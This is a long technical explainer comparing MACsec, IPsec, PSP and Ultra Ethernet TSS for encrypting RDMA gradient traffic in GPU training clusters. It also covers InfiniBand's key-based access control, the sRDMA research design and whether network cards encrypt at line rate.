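The first packet of each RDMA write contains 16 additional bytes: the memory address to write to, an access key for that memory, and the length of the write. An eavesdropper who reads these fields has much of the information needed to forge a write.

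### What each protocol encrypts

MACsec, an IEEE standard for Ethernet links, hides more of the traffic on the cable than the other three. The sending device leaves the source and destination hardware addresses readable and inserts a security header of up to 16 bytes, with a packet number and an identifier for the sending port. It encrypts everything after that, including the IP header, and adds a 16-byte authentication tag at the end. The tag also covers the readable fields, so an attacker cannot change them unnoticed. MACsec adds 32 bytes to each frame, or 24 if the sender omits its identifier, which it can do on a link with only two devices.

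IPsec encrypts IP packets using a packet format called ESP. In transport mode, the card keeps the original IP header and adds an 8-byte ESP header after it, containing a sequence number and a number that identifies the key. An 8-byte nonce follows, then the encrypted UDP header, RoCE headers and payload. With a 2-byte trailer, 2 bytes of padding and a 16-byte tag, ESP adds 36 bytes in total. In tunnel mode, the card also encrypts the original IP header and writes a new one in front, which raises the total added to 56 bytes. The tag doesn't cover the outermost IP header in either mode.

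Google designed PSP (PSP Security Protocol) as a simpler relative of IPsec for large data centres. In the layout described in Google's *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, the original IP header comes first, followed by a new UDP header, a PSP header, the rest of the original packet and a trailer with the tag. The UDP header takes 8 bytes, the PSP header 16 and the tag 16, so PSP adds 40 bytes.

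PSP's Crypt Offset setting leaves the first part of the original packet readable but still authenticated. An offset of 20 bytes would expose the original UDP header and the 12-byte RoCE header, so both network engineers and eavesdroppers could follow individual connections. The memory address and access key would stay encrypted because they come after those 20 bytes.

Ultra Ethernet's optional security layer, the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS), protects only packets sent over the Ultra Ethernet Transport (UET), its replacement for RoCE, so it cannot protect RoCE packets. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025), an industry group, defined TSS and UET in the first version of its specification. To use TSS, a cluster needs network cards that support UET and must send the gradient in UET packets.

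TSS adds a 12-byte header and a 16-byte tag, for a total of 28 bytes, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). A longer header with an explicit source identifier brings the total to 32 bytes. In the most protective setting, TSS encrypts everything after its own header, including UET's headers and the payload.

TSS can also authenticate the IP addresses, which ESP in transport mode and PSP do not. The tag covers one continuous stretch of readable bytes, and the card's settings determine where that stretch starts. Because the two addresses come at the end of an IP header, the stretch can include them and leave out earlier fields that switches need to change, such as congestion marks.

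| Protocol | Readable and unauthenticated | Readable but authenticated | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | None of the address or routing fields | Hardware addresses, MACsec header | IP header and everything after it |
| IPsec, transport mode | Ethernet and IP headers | ESP header | UDP and RoCE headers, payload |
| IPsec, tunnel mode | Ethernet header, new IP header | ESP header | Original IP header and everything after it |
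| PSP, transport mode | Ethernet and IP headers, new UDP header | PSP header, any fields before the Crypt Offset | Rest of the original packet |
| UET TSS | Ethernet header, IP fields that switches change | IP addresses, UDP header, TSS header | UET headers, payload |

The consortium has revised the specification three times since June 2025. The security chapter of Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) keeps the same main divisions. The current version was published in July, and Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only one change to TSS, which clarifies how cards create a mask that hides the nonce in one of the key modes.

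### How much bandwidth the extra bytes use

If an unencrypted packet occupies w bytes of link time and a protocol adds s bytes, the share of the link that encryption takes up is

s / (w + s)

For RoCE, w is 4,178 bytes with a full payload and 338 bytes with a 256-byte payload. A UET packet is larger before encryption because its standard transport headers take 56 bytes, so w is 4,218 and 378 bytes respectively. The UET figures leave out its optional checksum, which the TSS tag makes unnecessary.

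| Protocol | Bytes added | Share of link, 4,096-byte payload | Share of link, 256-byte payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | 32 | 0.76% | 8.6% |
| IPsec, transport mode | 36 | 0.85% | 9.6% |
| IPsec, tunnel mode | 56 | 1.32% | 14.2% |
| PSP, transport mode | 40 | 0.95% | 10.6% |
| UET TSS | 28 | 0.66% | 6.9% |

In the eight-GPU all-reduce from the earlier example, each GPU sends 448 MB in about 109,000 full packets. PSP would add 4.4 MB. On a 400 Gb/s port, the extra bytes take less than a tenth of a millisecond to send, compared with 9 milliseconds for the gradient.

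Switching from RoCE to UET would not save a cluster bandwidth, even though TSS adds the fewest bytes in the table. An encrypted UET packet uses 4,246 bytes of link capacity, compared with 4,218 for RoCE with PSP. UET repeats the full destination in every packet so that the receiving card can write packets to memory in any order.

The overhead is proportionally much larger for small packets. A RoCE acknowledgement, which has no payload, takes up 86 bytes of link capacity without PSP and 126 with it. Large gradient exchanges consist almost entirely of full packets, so this overhead matters more for jobs that exchange many short messages.

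The bytes that encryption adds must also fit within the network's maximum packet size. RoCE payload sizes are powers of two, so if an encrypted packet with a 4,096-byte payload is too big, the card has to drop to 2,048 bytes, which doubles the number of packets and headers. Operators can avoid this by configuring switches to accept larger packets.

These figures count only bytes on the wire. They don't measure whether a card's encryption circuits can process packets at the link's full speed.

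### Where the data becomes readable again

With MACsec, a switch decrypts each packet as it arrives, reads the IP header to choose an output port, and encrypts the packet again with the key for the next cable. The gradient data in the packet is unencrypted in the switch's memory until then. In a network with three layers of switches, a packet between distant nodes passes through five switches and is readable in each of them.

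MACsec encrypts the IP header, so every switch that routes a packet needs a key to read its destination. Because packets take different routes, the customer has to trust every switch that might carry the job's traffic, including its firmware and administrators. MACsec therefore protects against someone who taps a cable, but not against a compromised switch or a hostile operator who controls the switches.

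MACsec does have one advantage for training. It lets switches add gradients together, as in NVIDIA's SHARP, while still protecting the cables.

IPsec, PSP and TSS take the switches out of the trusted computing base, because only the endpoints have the keys. With IPsec, the endpoints are often gateways at the edge of a network, which leaves data unencrypted between each gateway and the nodes behind it. For training traffic, encryption has to start and end in the nodes' own network cards.

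Ultra Ethernet's protection stops at the network card. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires a trusted portion of the card to handle keys and encryption, but its specification doesn't cover the path from the card into the node. It leaves attestation and key distribution to each implementer. Hoefler and colleagues recommend combining TSS with TDISP, which corresponds to the trusted-card design.

The three end-to-end protocols also differ in how much traffic one compromised node can expose. IPsec and PSP can use separate keys for each pair of endpoints or each connection. In TSS, all members of a group called a secure domain start from the same key, so a compromised member could decrypt traffic it captured from other members. The operator can limit the damage by giving each job its own domain, but a large training run would still put thousands of cards in one domain.

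Keeping switches untrusted makes it harder to manage congestion. Switches mark packets to warn of full buffers, and the endpoints cannot authenticate those marks. A compromised switch could mark packets falsely and slow the job down. Ultra Ethernet also allows an overloaded switch to trim a packet by cutting off the payload and forwarding the headers, so that the receiver can quickly request the packet again. Trimming also removes the authentication tag.

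The receiver can still decrypt the start of a trimmed packet, because AES-GCM decryption does not need the rest of the message. But an attacker could have altered those bytes, so the specification lets cards use trimmed packets only to detect losses and control congestion. A trimmed packet cannot open a connection or write to memory.

### What an observer can still learn

MACsec hides which nodes are communicating. Someone tapping a cable sees only the hardware addresses of the devices at either end, which they probably know already. The end-to-end protocols leave IP addresses readable on every cable so switches can route packets. IPsec's tunnel mode hides the original addresses, but if the tunnel runs directly between two cards, the new header identifies the same pair.

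TSS headers also contain a number that identifies the secure domain, so if each job has its own domain, an observer can tell which nodes belong to the same job. Each header includes a counter that the card increases by one for every packet it sends in that domain. An observer who catches two packets from a card can subtract the counters to find how many the card sent in between, even if most of them took other routes. Someone who also knows how long a training step takes could use this count to estimate the model's size.

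An ESP sequence number also reveals a packet count for traffic between one pair of endpoints. PSP requires only that each nonce be unique under its key, so what the nonce reveals depends on how the network card generates it.

In their usual settings, all four protocols leave packet sizes and timing visible. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium explicitly excludes from the TSS threat model attacks that use this information.

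Hiding packet sizes would add fairly little traffic during training, because most packets are already full and the network card would only need to pad the rest. IPsec supports this padding, as well as dummy packets. Hiding timing would add far more traffic, because the card would have to send at a constant rate and fill the quiet periods with dummy data. If a job uses its links a fifth of the time, this would multiply its traffic by five. The card could send real data in place of dummy data as soon as it was ready, so the job might not slow down much, but other jobs on the same network would lose capacity.

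Hiding which nodes communicate would be harder still when the addresses are readable. In a ring of eight nodes, each node sends gradients to one neighbour. To hide which one, it would have to send the same amount to all seven other nodes. An exchange that already uses the port's full bandwidth would then take seven times as long, which is too slow for any large training run.

### Replayed packets and packets that arrive out of order

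An authentication tag does not prove that a packet is new, so an attacker could replay old gradient data to overwrite newer data. Receivers track packet numbers to prevent this.

Replay protection is simplest in MACsec because packets normally stay in order on a single cable, so the receiver can require each packet number to be higher than the last. An administrator can let the receiver accept slightly late packets, but it then no longer detects duplicates within the permitted range.

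IPsec uses a sliding window to detect replayed packets. The receiver stores the highest sequence number it has accepted and keeps one bit for each recent number below it, marking whether that packet has arrived. It rejects a packet whose bit is already set. It also rejects any packet older than the window, because it no longer has a record of whether that packet arrived. The IPsec standard recommends a window of 64 packets.

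That window is small for a fast network. At 800 Gb/s, a sender can transmit about 24 million full packets per second, so 64 packets cover only 2.7 microseconds. Suppose the sender spreads its packets over two paths, and one path takes 10 microseconds longer. It sends about 240 packets in that time, so a packet on the slower path can arrive with a number about 240 below the highest one accepted, far outside the window. The receiver would reject such packets as possible replays, and the sender would have to send them again.

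Spreading packets across paths is still useful in training networks despite this problem. Switches traditionally choose a path by hashing a packet's addresses and port numbers, so all packets of one connection follow the same path. If two busy connections land on the same path, each gets half the bandwidth. In an example network with 64 endpoints, Hoefler and colleagues put the chance of such a collision at 25% for two connections within the same group of 16 endpoints, where there are four possible paths, and 6.25% between groups, where there are 16. Ultra Ethernet avoids long-lasting collisions through packet spraying, which lets the card change a value in the header for every packet and so usually changes the path.

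ESP makes it difficult to spread traffic across paths because it encrypts the UDP source port that RoCE varies for this purpose. A switch that chooses paths using only the addresses still visible will send all traffic between two cards along one path, which keeps packets in order but balances the network poorly. Engineers can wrap the ESP packet in another UDP header with a varying source port, which adds 8 bytes. Packets can then arrive out of order within an IPsec replay window, even if each RoCE connection keeps to one path, because several connections may share that window.

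A larger window would solve most of this. A window of 4,096 packets covers about 170 microseconds at 800 Gb/s and takes 512 bytes. In a cluster with 8,000 cards, a card that communicated with all the others would need about 4 MB for its windows. That is a lot of fast memory for a network card, but most cards exchange data with far fewer others.

PSP has no replay window, so it can accept packets in any order and leaves replay protection to the protocol inside the encrypted packet. A window would require the receiver to store a record for each connection, which PSP's design avoids. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* explains that the receiver can compute each connection's key from a single key stored on the device. PSP also adds a UDP header, which gives the sender a port number to vary.

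RoCE provides only limited protection against replayed packets. It normally rejects duplicates, but its 24-bit sequence number starts over after about 16.8 million packets, which a single connection running at 800 Gb/s would send in 0.7 seconds. An attacker could hold a recorded packet until its sequence number was about to be reused, then insert it just before the genuine one. If the key hadn't changed, the old packet would pass both the PSP and RoCE checks. The attack needs precise timing, and sequence numbers take longer to repeat when connections share a port, but PSP alone does not rule it out. The network card could also keep a record of used nonces, but this would take up the memory that PSP was meant to save.

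TSS also leaves replay protection to the transport, but the consortium designed the two together. A UET receiver already records which packets have arrived so that it can request missing ones, and it uses the same record to reject duplicates. It can also give the sender a limit on how far past the oldest missing packet to transmit. A sender that respects this limit stays within the range that the record covers, so the receiver doesn't have to discard valid packets just because they took a slow path.

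UET's sequence numbers are 32 bits long, and an encrypted connection must close after about two billion packets so that old numbers aren't mistaken for new ones. A single connection running at 800 Gb/s would reach that limit in about 90 seconds.

Opening a connection needs separate protection against replay. UET creates connections quickly and deletes them when they fall idle, so an attacker might replay a connection's opening packet after the receiver has deleted that connection. The specification offers two defences. In the first, the sender requests a starting number and the receiver picks one at random, which adds a round trip. In the second, the receiver stores a minimum starting number for the secure domain and raises it whenever a connection closes. The receiver rejects replayed opening packets because their numbers are below the minimum, while a sender that knows the current minimum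 can begin without delay.

These defences apply to UET's two reliable modes that track every packet, including the one that Hoefler and colleagues describe as the default for bulk data. Another mode, for operations that are harmless to repeat, saves memory by not tracking duplicates. In this mode, an attacker could replay an old write after the program had written new data to the same location. Ultra Ethernet offers the mode only in its profile for scientific computing, and operators can turn it off.

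TSS also limits how many forged packets an attacker can try. If too many packets fail authentication, the card must drop all traffic in that secure domain and alert the key management system. This protects the cipher, but an attacker who can insert packets can use it to stop a training job. The operator can raise the threshold to make such an attack harder, but that also allows more attempts at forgery.

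### Whether to use several protocols together

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that AI data centres need MACsec to protect individual links, IPsec to protect traffic between clusters or data centres, and TSS to separate jobs within a cluster. The article promotes Rambus, which sells circuit designs for all three and advertises rates of up to 1.6 Tb/s for its *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)*. Broadcom (2026), which makes switches and network cards, also lists MACsec, PSP and TSS among the security options for AI networks.

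The argument has some merit apart from the sales interest. Adding MACsec to an end-to-end protocol hides the IP addresses, domain numbers and packet counters from anyone who taps a cable. It also protects other traffic on the link, such as the messages that switches exchange to work out routes. TSS and MACsec together add 60 bytes per packet, which takes up only 1.4% of the link's bandwidth with a full payload but 13.7% with a 256-byte payload.

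But for a confidential training cluster, an end-to-end protocol is more important than MACsec because it protects the gradients and weights from both cable taps and switches. MACsec alone leaves them readable in every switch. Running IPsec and TSS between the same two cards would mostly encrypt the same data twice. Using all three makes more sense across a company's whole network, where different kinds of traffic need different protection, than on any single packet.

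For a cluster that already uses RoCE, the practical end-to-end choices are IPsec and PSP, because TSS requires moving to UET. None of the four protocols covers native InfiniBand, which has its own packet format and link layer.

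## Can InfiniBand traffic be encrypted at all?

NVIDIA's public documents describe no way for a network card to encrypt native InfiniBand traffic. InfiniBand controls access with keys, but these are more like passwords than encryption keys, because packets carry them in readable form and the receiving card checks that they match. Researchers published a design for encryption in 2020, but no product appears to have adopted it. An operator who needs encryption has to encrypt the data before it reaches the card, or use Ethernet instead.

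### How InfiniBand controls access

A central program called the subnet manager controls each InfiniBand network. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, the subnet manager finds every card and switch, gives each card a local address, tells the switches how to forward packets, and sets the rules for which nodes may communicate. It enforces these settings with keys, and the nodes use other keys among themselves.

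| Key | What it controls | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Management key (M_Key) | Changes to a port's settings | Subnet manager |
| Partition key (P_Key) | Which nodes can exchange packets | Subnet manager |
| Queue key (Q_Key) | Delivery of messages sent without a connection | The communicating nodes |
| Local key (L_Key) | A program's use of memory on its own node | Network card |
| Remote key (R_Key) | Reads and writes from other nodes | Network card |
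| Subnet manager key (SM_Key) | Taking over as subnet manager | Administrator |

Partition keys separate customers, much as VLANs do on Ethernet. Each key has 16 bits, of which 15 identify the partition and one marks the node as a full or limited member. A card or switch accepts a packet only if the 15 bits match an entry in its table and at least one of the two nodes is a full member, so two limited members cannot communicate. NVIDIA recommends making every ordinary node a limited member of the default partition, so it can reach the management server but not other customers' nodes. A training job then gets its own partition, in which its nodes are full members.

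A program can only send packets with partition keys from the table that the subnet manager has written into the card. To use another customer's key, it would first have to change that table, which requires the port's 64-bit management key.

Remote keys restrict RDMA access to a node's memory. Before a node can receive gradients by RDMA, its software registers a buffer with the network card, which returns a remote key. The node sends this key and the buffer's address to its neighbour in the ring, and the neighbour includes both in the first packet of each write. The receiving card checks that the key matches the buffer, and that the connection and the buffer belong to the same protection domain, which is a group of connections and buffers that the program has set up to work together. If either check fails, the card drops the packet.

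NVIDIA's guide describes all these keys as access tokens, "not involved in cryptographic operations." NVIDIA's blog post *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* gives speed as the reason, contrasting the keys with "complex cryptographic protocols to secure every byte (which can impact speed)." The post's closing paragraph also mentions encrypted key exchanges, but neither document describes one.

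The speed argument is weaker now than when engineers designed InfiniBand. NVIDIA builds circuits for IPsec and PSP into the 800 Gb/s ConnectX-9, so it evidently considers the overhead of encryption acceptable on Ethernet. Another reason is that InfiniBand's developers assumed data centres were physically secure and put performance and cost first (Diamond, Graham and Clark, *Securing InfiniBand Traffic with Bluefield-2 Data Processing Units*, 2022).

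### What central control is good for

NVIDIA has a good case for central control when the adversary is another customer on the same network. On many Ethernet networks, administrators configure endpoints separately, and a mistake on one of them can open a path between customers. An InfiniBand node cannot choose its own partition, and hardware in the card and switch checks every packet, so taking over a server's operating system is not enough to bypass the checks. Encryption would not replace this protection, because another customer could still flood a job's nodes with packets the job couldn't read. With partitions, the switch drops those packets at the sender's port.

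The subnet manager also helps operators notice attacks. Cards and switches send it an alert when a packet has the wrong key or when a device appears in an unexpected place.

According to NVIDIA's security guide, a compromised card can report a false identifier or claim to be a switch. NVIDIA's blog post therefore overstates the protection when it describes spoofing as nearly impossible because every device has a built-in 64-bit identifier. The guide recommends giving the subnet manager a file that lists which device should be at the end of each cable, so that the manager can refuse any other device.

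InfiniBand's partitions and keys don't protect a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator runs the subnet manager, assigns the partitions and owns the switches. Someone who taps a cable can also read the keys along with the data.

### What attackers can do with readable keys

Diamond and colleagues explain that nodes send partition keys and connection-level keys across the network in plaintext when they start RDMA transfers. As with RoCE, an eavesdropper could use a copied remote key and address to forge a write. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes this security model as suitable for a trusted supercomputer but risky in a public cloud, where a leaked key or a configuration mistake could let one customer read or corrupt another's data. Because RDMA bypasses the CPU, software on the victim's machine may not detect this.

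InfiniBand's other checks do not stop a capable attacker on the network path. Cards reject packets with an unexpected sequence number or a wrong checksum, but an attacker can read the sequence number. The checksum detects accidental damage and uses no secret, so anyone can calculate it.

An attacker without a tap has to guess these values. A remote key has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, but *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) found that some RDMA implementations generated connection numbers and memory keys in predictable patterns, so knowing one value could help an attacker work out others.

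The ReDMArk team published a list of the attack types with its code. They include impersonating another node to inject packets, accessing memory without permission, forcing connections into an error state, and slowing other programs by using up a card's resources. In *sRDMA*, a talk for an RDMA industry workshop, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight mitigations. Some of the mitigations work on existing networks. For example, choosing key values at random makes them much harder to guess, but it doesn't stop an eavesdropper from reading them in the packets.

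### sRDMA, a design for encrypting InfiniBand

Proposals to fix this go back at least to 2005, when Manhee Lee and colleagues suggested replacing one of InfiniBand's checksums with an authentication code that requires a secret key. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) presents a fuller design that adds authentication and encryption to InfiniBand's own transport layer and also works with RoCE.

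sRDMA adds a secure type of queue pair, the send and receive queues that the network card manages at each end of an RDMA connection. The program using it installs a secret key in the card and chooses one of three levels of protection. Header authentication proves which node sent a packet but does not cover the payload. Packet authentication covers both the headers and the payload. The highest level also encrypts the payload and still authenticates the routing and transport headers, which remain readable. Training traffic needs the highest level because the other two leave gradients readable.

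sRDMA places a 16-byte security header after InfiniBand's normal transport header. It uses three reserved bits in the transport header to indicate the length of the authentication tag. If all three are zero, the packet is an ordinary one, so secure and ordinary connections can share a network. Switches need no new keys because the routing header stays readable. A packet from the middle of a gradient chunk is about 4,122 bytes long on native InfiniBand, so the extra header would use 0.4% of the bandwidth.

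sRDMA also solves the replay problem that RoCE has under PSP, where the 24-bit packet sequence numbers repeat. A card sending 200 million small packets per second would use them all in about 80 milliseconds. In sRDMA, both ends keep a 64-bit counter, which would last more than 2,900 years at that rate, and transmit only its lowest 24 bits. The receiver works out the rest from the packets it has recently accepted. If an attacker resends an old packet when its 24-bit number comes up again, the receiver reconstructs a different 64-bit number and the tag no longer matches.

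Keys and counters take up memory in the card, which matters when a node has thousands of connections. With a separate key for each, sRDMA stores 26 bytes per connection, or 208 KB for 8,000 connections. Taranov and colleagues reduce this by installing one key for a whole protection domain and calculating the others from it:

connection key = PRF(domain key, port addresses and queue-pair numbers of both ends)

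A PRF, or pseudorandom function, produces output that nobody can predict without the domain key. Both ends calculate the same connection key without exchanging it. The card then stores 16 bytes for the domain key and 10 bytes per connection for the counter, about 80 KB in total. The drawback, as with a secure domain in Ultra Ethernet, is that one compromised member could decrypt traffic it captured from the others.

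sRDMA replaces the weak protection of remote keys as well. In ordinary InfiniBand, any node that holds a remote key may be able to use it, although programs can restrict some memory to a single connection. sRDMA makes access depend on a cryptographic check for a specific range of addresses. A node could open only the part of a buffer that a neighbour needs, and nodes can pass on their access rights to others.

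#### The prototype and its results

The team built a prototype on the Broadcom Stingray PS225, a programmable card with eight Arm processor cores, 8 GB of memory and hardware support for encryption. The sending server passed data to its card, which protected each packet and sent it on. The receiving card checked the packet and wrote the data to the destination server's memory. According to the abstract on co-author Torsten Hoefler's website, the implementation reached line rate and added less than 9% to latency. Neither figure appears in the abstract that USENIX published with the paper.

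An extra 9% of latency would hardly affect large gradient exchanges. If one hop normally took 5 microseconds, the 14 rounds of the eight-GPU all-reduce would take about 6 microseconds longer in total, compared with 9 milliseconds for the whole exchange at 400 Gb/s. The bandwidth result is less relevant to modern clusters. The prototype used the Stingray PS225, an Ethernet card, so it tested the design on RoCE rather than InfiniBand, and the card's 25 Gb/s ports have one thirty-second of the speed of an 800 Gb/s port.

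In a confidential cluster, sRDMA would fit only the trusted-card design, because the card handles readable data.

#### Whether any product uses it

No commercial network card appears to support sRDMA. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025), a paper on sharing supercomputer networks between customers, discusses it only as related research. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) still describes RDMA as having no built-in encryption.

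NVIDIA's manual for the ConnectX-9 also suggests that the card cannot encrypt native InfiniBand traffic. The manual lists compliance with version 1.7 of the InfiniBand specification and includes IPsec and PSP under encryption, but it lists no encryption for native InfiniBand. End-to-end encryption would have to take place in the card, so new switches alone could not provide it. Manuals can omit features, but NVIDIA would probably have mentioned this one, because payload encryption would be a major selling point in a product for cloud data centres.

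Google instead replaced the standard RDMA protocol. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) described a card, already in Google's production data centres, that encrypted remote memory traffic at 100 Gb/s and 100 million operations per second and could change keys with little disruption. Encrypted remote memory access was therefore practical in hardware by 2020, at least for a company that could design its own protocol and cards.

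### What an operator can do now

An operator can run IP over InfiniBand, which makes the card look like an ordinary network interface to the operating system. IPsec can then encrypt the IP packets, but the training job loses native RDMA. Bångsbo and colleagues compared unencrypted TCP and RDMA on 40 Gb/s cards. RDMA writes reached 37.2 Gb/s with a latency of 0.74 microseconds, while TCP reached 21.6 Gb/s with a latency of 8.95 microseconds. Their network was Ethernet and their cards were several generations old, so the exact ratio won't carry over. But IP over InfiniBand sends data through the operating system, as TCP does, and IPsec would add encryption work.

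Native RDMA still works if the data is encrypted before it reaches the card, because the card can send encrypted bytes like any others. Taranov objects that this gives up much of RDMA's benefit, because the CPUs have to encrypt and decrypt everything and the card, which cannot check packets, will still accept forged or replayed ones.

In a confidential virtual machine, those objections matter less. The data already has to pass through the CPU when GPUDirect RDMA is unavailable, and the software can detect forged or replayed chunks by checking tags and counting messages. But the CPUs would still have trouble encrypting data as fast as the network can carry it, unless NVIDIA moved the encryption into the GPU.

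Bångsbo and colleagues instead programmed an Intel Tofino switch to encrypt RDMA packets with AES-128. Every 16 bytes of payload took ten passes through the switch's processing pipeline, so a 4,096-byte payload would need 2,560 passes. Throughput peaked at 1.9 Gb/s with 128-byte payloads. With 256-byte payloads, the switch lost 18% of packets even at 0.03 Gb/s. The switch also used ECB, a weak cipher mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically, and had no defence against altered or replayed packets. Even a faster version would leave data readable between the sending node and the first switch.

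A company that trains models in its own locked building, with its own staff, may accept readable traffic if it also uses InfiniBand's access controls properly. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommend a separate partition for each customer, a different management key for each port, and a fixed list of machines that may act as subnet manager. Operators should also block management packets from all other servers and replace the management keys every 24 hours. These steps make it harder for a co-tenant to take control of the network, but they don't hide gradients from an insider with a cable tap. A customer renting the cluster would have to trust the operator completely.

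Ethernet is the only one of these options that lets the network card do the encryption. Despite their paper's title, Diamond and colleagues ran their tests on Ethernet, encrypting RoCE traffic with IPsec, because native InfiniBand does not use the IP addresses that IPsec needs. The ConnectX-9 supports both Ethernet and InfiniBand, so a buyer may be able to use the same model of card with different switches.

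An operator that switches to Ethernet loses InfiniBand's subnet manager and has to separate customers with Ethernet's own tools. The training job also loses SHARP, InfiniBand's in-network addition, though end-to-end encryption would rule that out anyway. Replacing the switches in an existing InfiniBand cluster could cost more than the operator is willing to pay. In that case, the main way to protect data from the operator is to encrypt it before it reaches the network card. For a new confidential cluster, Ethernet is the better choice if its network cards can encrypt data as fast as the GPUs send it.

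## Do network cards really encrypt at line rate?

Independent tests have shown a network card encrypting RDMA traffic at close to full speed, but only on a 100 Gb/s link. Training clusters now use 400 and 800 Gb/s ports, and NVIDIA's manuals give no separate speed for encrypted traffic on these. Engineers can build encryption circuits fast enough for those ports, so the greater practical risk is that packets leave the card's fast path and either pass through software that is roughly ten times slower or go out unencrypted.

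### How a card encrypts packets as they pass

With inline offload, the encryption circuits sit on the same path that every packet takes through the card. For an outgoing gradient chunk protected by IPsec, the card does the following:

1. It cuts the chunk into packets and adds the RoCE, UDP and IP headers, as it would without encryption.
2. It compares each packet's addresses with a table of rules. The matching rule points to a security association, the record that holds the key, a packet counter and the other settings for traffic in that direction.
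3. It inserts the ESP header and builds the nonce from a 32-bit value stored with the key and a 64-bit value that it sends in the packet.
4. Its AES-GCM circuits encrypt the packet and add the authentication tag at the end.

The receiving card uses the identifier in the ESP header to find its copy of the key. It rebuilds the nonce, decrypts the packet and checks the tag, then removes the IPsec fields and passes an ordinary RoCE packet to its RDMA circuits. The card must hold the packet until it has checked the tag, but a full packet takes only 42 nanoseconds to arrive at 800 Gb/s.

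AES-GCM can run this fast because it works on many parts of a packet at once. It divides the data into 16-byte blocks and encrypts block i as

C_i = P_i ⊕ AES(K, nonce ‖ i + 1)

where P_i is the readable block, K is the key, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. No block depends on the one before it, so separate circuits can encrypt neighbouring blocks at the same time.

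The tag is harder to compute in parallel. The card keeps a running value Y and updates it with each encrypted block:

Y_i = (Y_{i−1} ⊕ C_i) · H

Here H is a constant derived from the key, and the dot is a special multiplication of 128-bit numbers. Each step seems to need the previous result, but the card can calculate powers of H in advance and process several blocks together. For four blocks, the update becomes

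Y_{i+4} = (Y_i ⊕ C_{i+1}) · H⁴ ⊕ C_{i+2} · H³ ⊕ C_{i+3} · H² ⊕ C_{i+4} · H

and four multipliers can work side by side.

An 800 Gb/s port carries 6.25 billion AES blocks per second in each direction. A circuit with a separate stage for each AES round can finish one block per clock cycle, so at 1 GHz a card would need seven such circuits for sending and seven for receiving. A 400 Gb/s port would need four for each direction.

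Some cards also have look-aside accelerators, which encrypt data when a program calls them. In *TurboRetry*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used these on a BlueField-3 to defend web servers against floods of connection requests. They explain that most of the card's accelerators and its 16 Arm processor cores lie off the main packet path, and that reaching them adds considerable delay. Their system handled 3 million packets per second without loss, but a 400 Gb/s port carries about 12 million full-size RoCE packets per second, so training traffic needs the inline circuits.

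### Why RDMA needs packet offload

NVIDIA's cards can do either part of the IPsec work or nearly all of it. With crypto offload, the card only encrypts and decrypts, while the operating system chooses the security association, assigns the sequence number and builds the ESP header. According to NVIDIA's *IPsec Crypto Offload*, crypto offload needs support in both the operating system and the card's firmware, and the hardware handles only AES-GCM.

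With packet offload, which older documentation calls full offload, the card also does the matching and builds the headers, but software still supplies the keys and rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) cites a test in which IPsec ran ten times as fast in a BlueField card's hardware as in software.

IPsec can encrypt RDMA traffic only with packet offload. A program asks the card to send a block of memory and the card creates the packets, so the operating system never has a packet to add an ESP header to. NVIDIA's *IPsec Packet Offload* likewise describes RoCE packets as outside the network stack and unusable with IPsec unless the hardware does all the IPsec processing.

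TLS offload doesn't solve the problem either, because TLS normally protects TCP connections and RoCE doesn't use TCP. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) reviews how the ConnectX-6 Dx and ConnectX-7 speed up TLS. It also calls IPsec and PSP incompatible with trusted execution environments, which is true unless the environment admits the card, as in the trusted-card design.

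For packet offload, NVIDIA requires Linux 6.6 or later, a mode in which the card's internal switch forwards packets by rule, and a particular setting for how the card stores those rules. The administrator must install the first IPsec rule before any offloaded forwarding rule. The command that installs a key must include the word "packet" to request this type of offload. If virtual machines share the card, the administrator must enable packet offload for each virtual card.

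NVIDIA's general example sets the replay window to 64 packets, which is too small for a fast network that delivers packets out of order. Its RDMA example sets no window. An operator who copies either example should choose a suitable window size and check that the card supports it.

### What vendors specify

NVIDIA rates the ConnectX-7 at 400 Gb/s and lists inline hardware for TLS, IPsec and MACsec. The BlueField-3 uses the same generation of network chip and has the same top speed. NVIDIA lists inline IPsec and TLS for it, and includes MACsec among its supported standards. NVIDIA rates both the ConnectX-9 and the BlueField-4 at 800 Gb/s. For the ConnectX-9, it lists IPsec and PSP but not MACsec.

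These are all port speeds. A card could reach 800 Gb/s with unencrypted packets and still encrypt more slowly, even with IPsec circuits. In a blog post on BlueField-3's IPsec software, NVIDIA (2023) promised improved performance and "many thousands of concurrent connections" but gave no throughput figure.

NVIDIA warns in its documentation for both kinds of offload that the older BlueField-2 and ConnectX-6 Dx may have limited bandwidth when an application uses 100 Gb/s or more and much of the traffic is IPsec. The warning does not cover the ConnectX-7 or later cards, which suggests that NVIDIA fixed the limitation, but a measurement would be needed to confirm this.

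Other makers sell similar cards. Chelsio's *Accelerated Inline IPsec Communication with T7* (2026) presents a performance comparison for a card with ports of up to 400 Gb/s that offloads both IPsec and RoCE. Since Chelsio makes the card, the comparison is not independent evidence.

### The BlueField-2 experiments

The most detailed independent tests date from 2022 and come from the Air Force Institute of Technology, a US military graduate school. The BlueField-2 was the first card that researchers there could get to encrypt IPsec traffic in hardware. They had already tried and failed with the BlueField-1 and two of NVIDIA's Innova cards.

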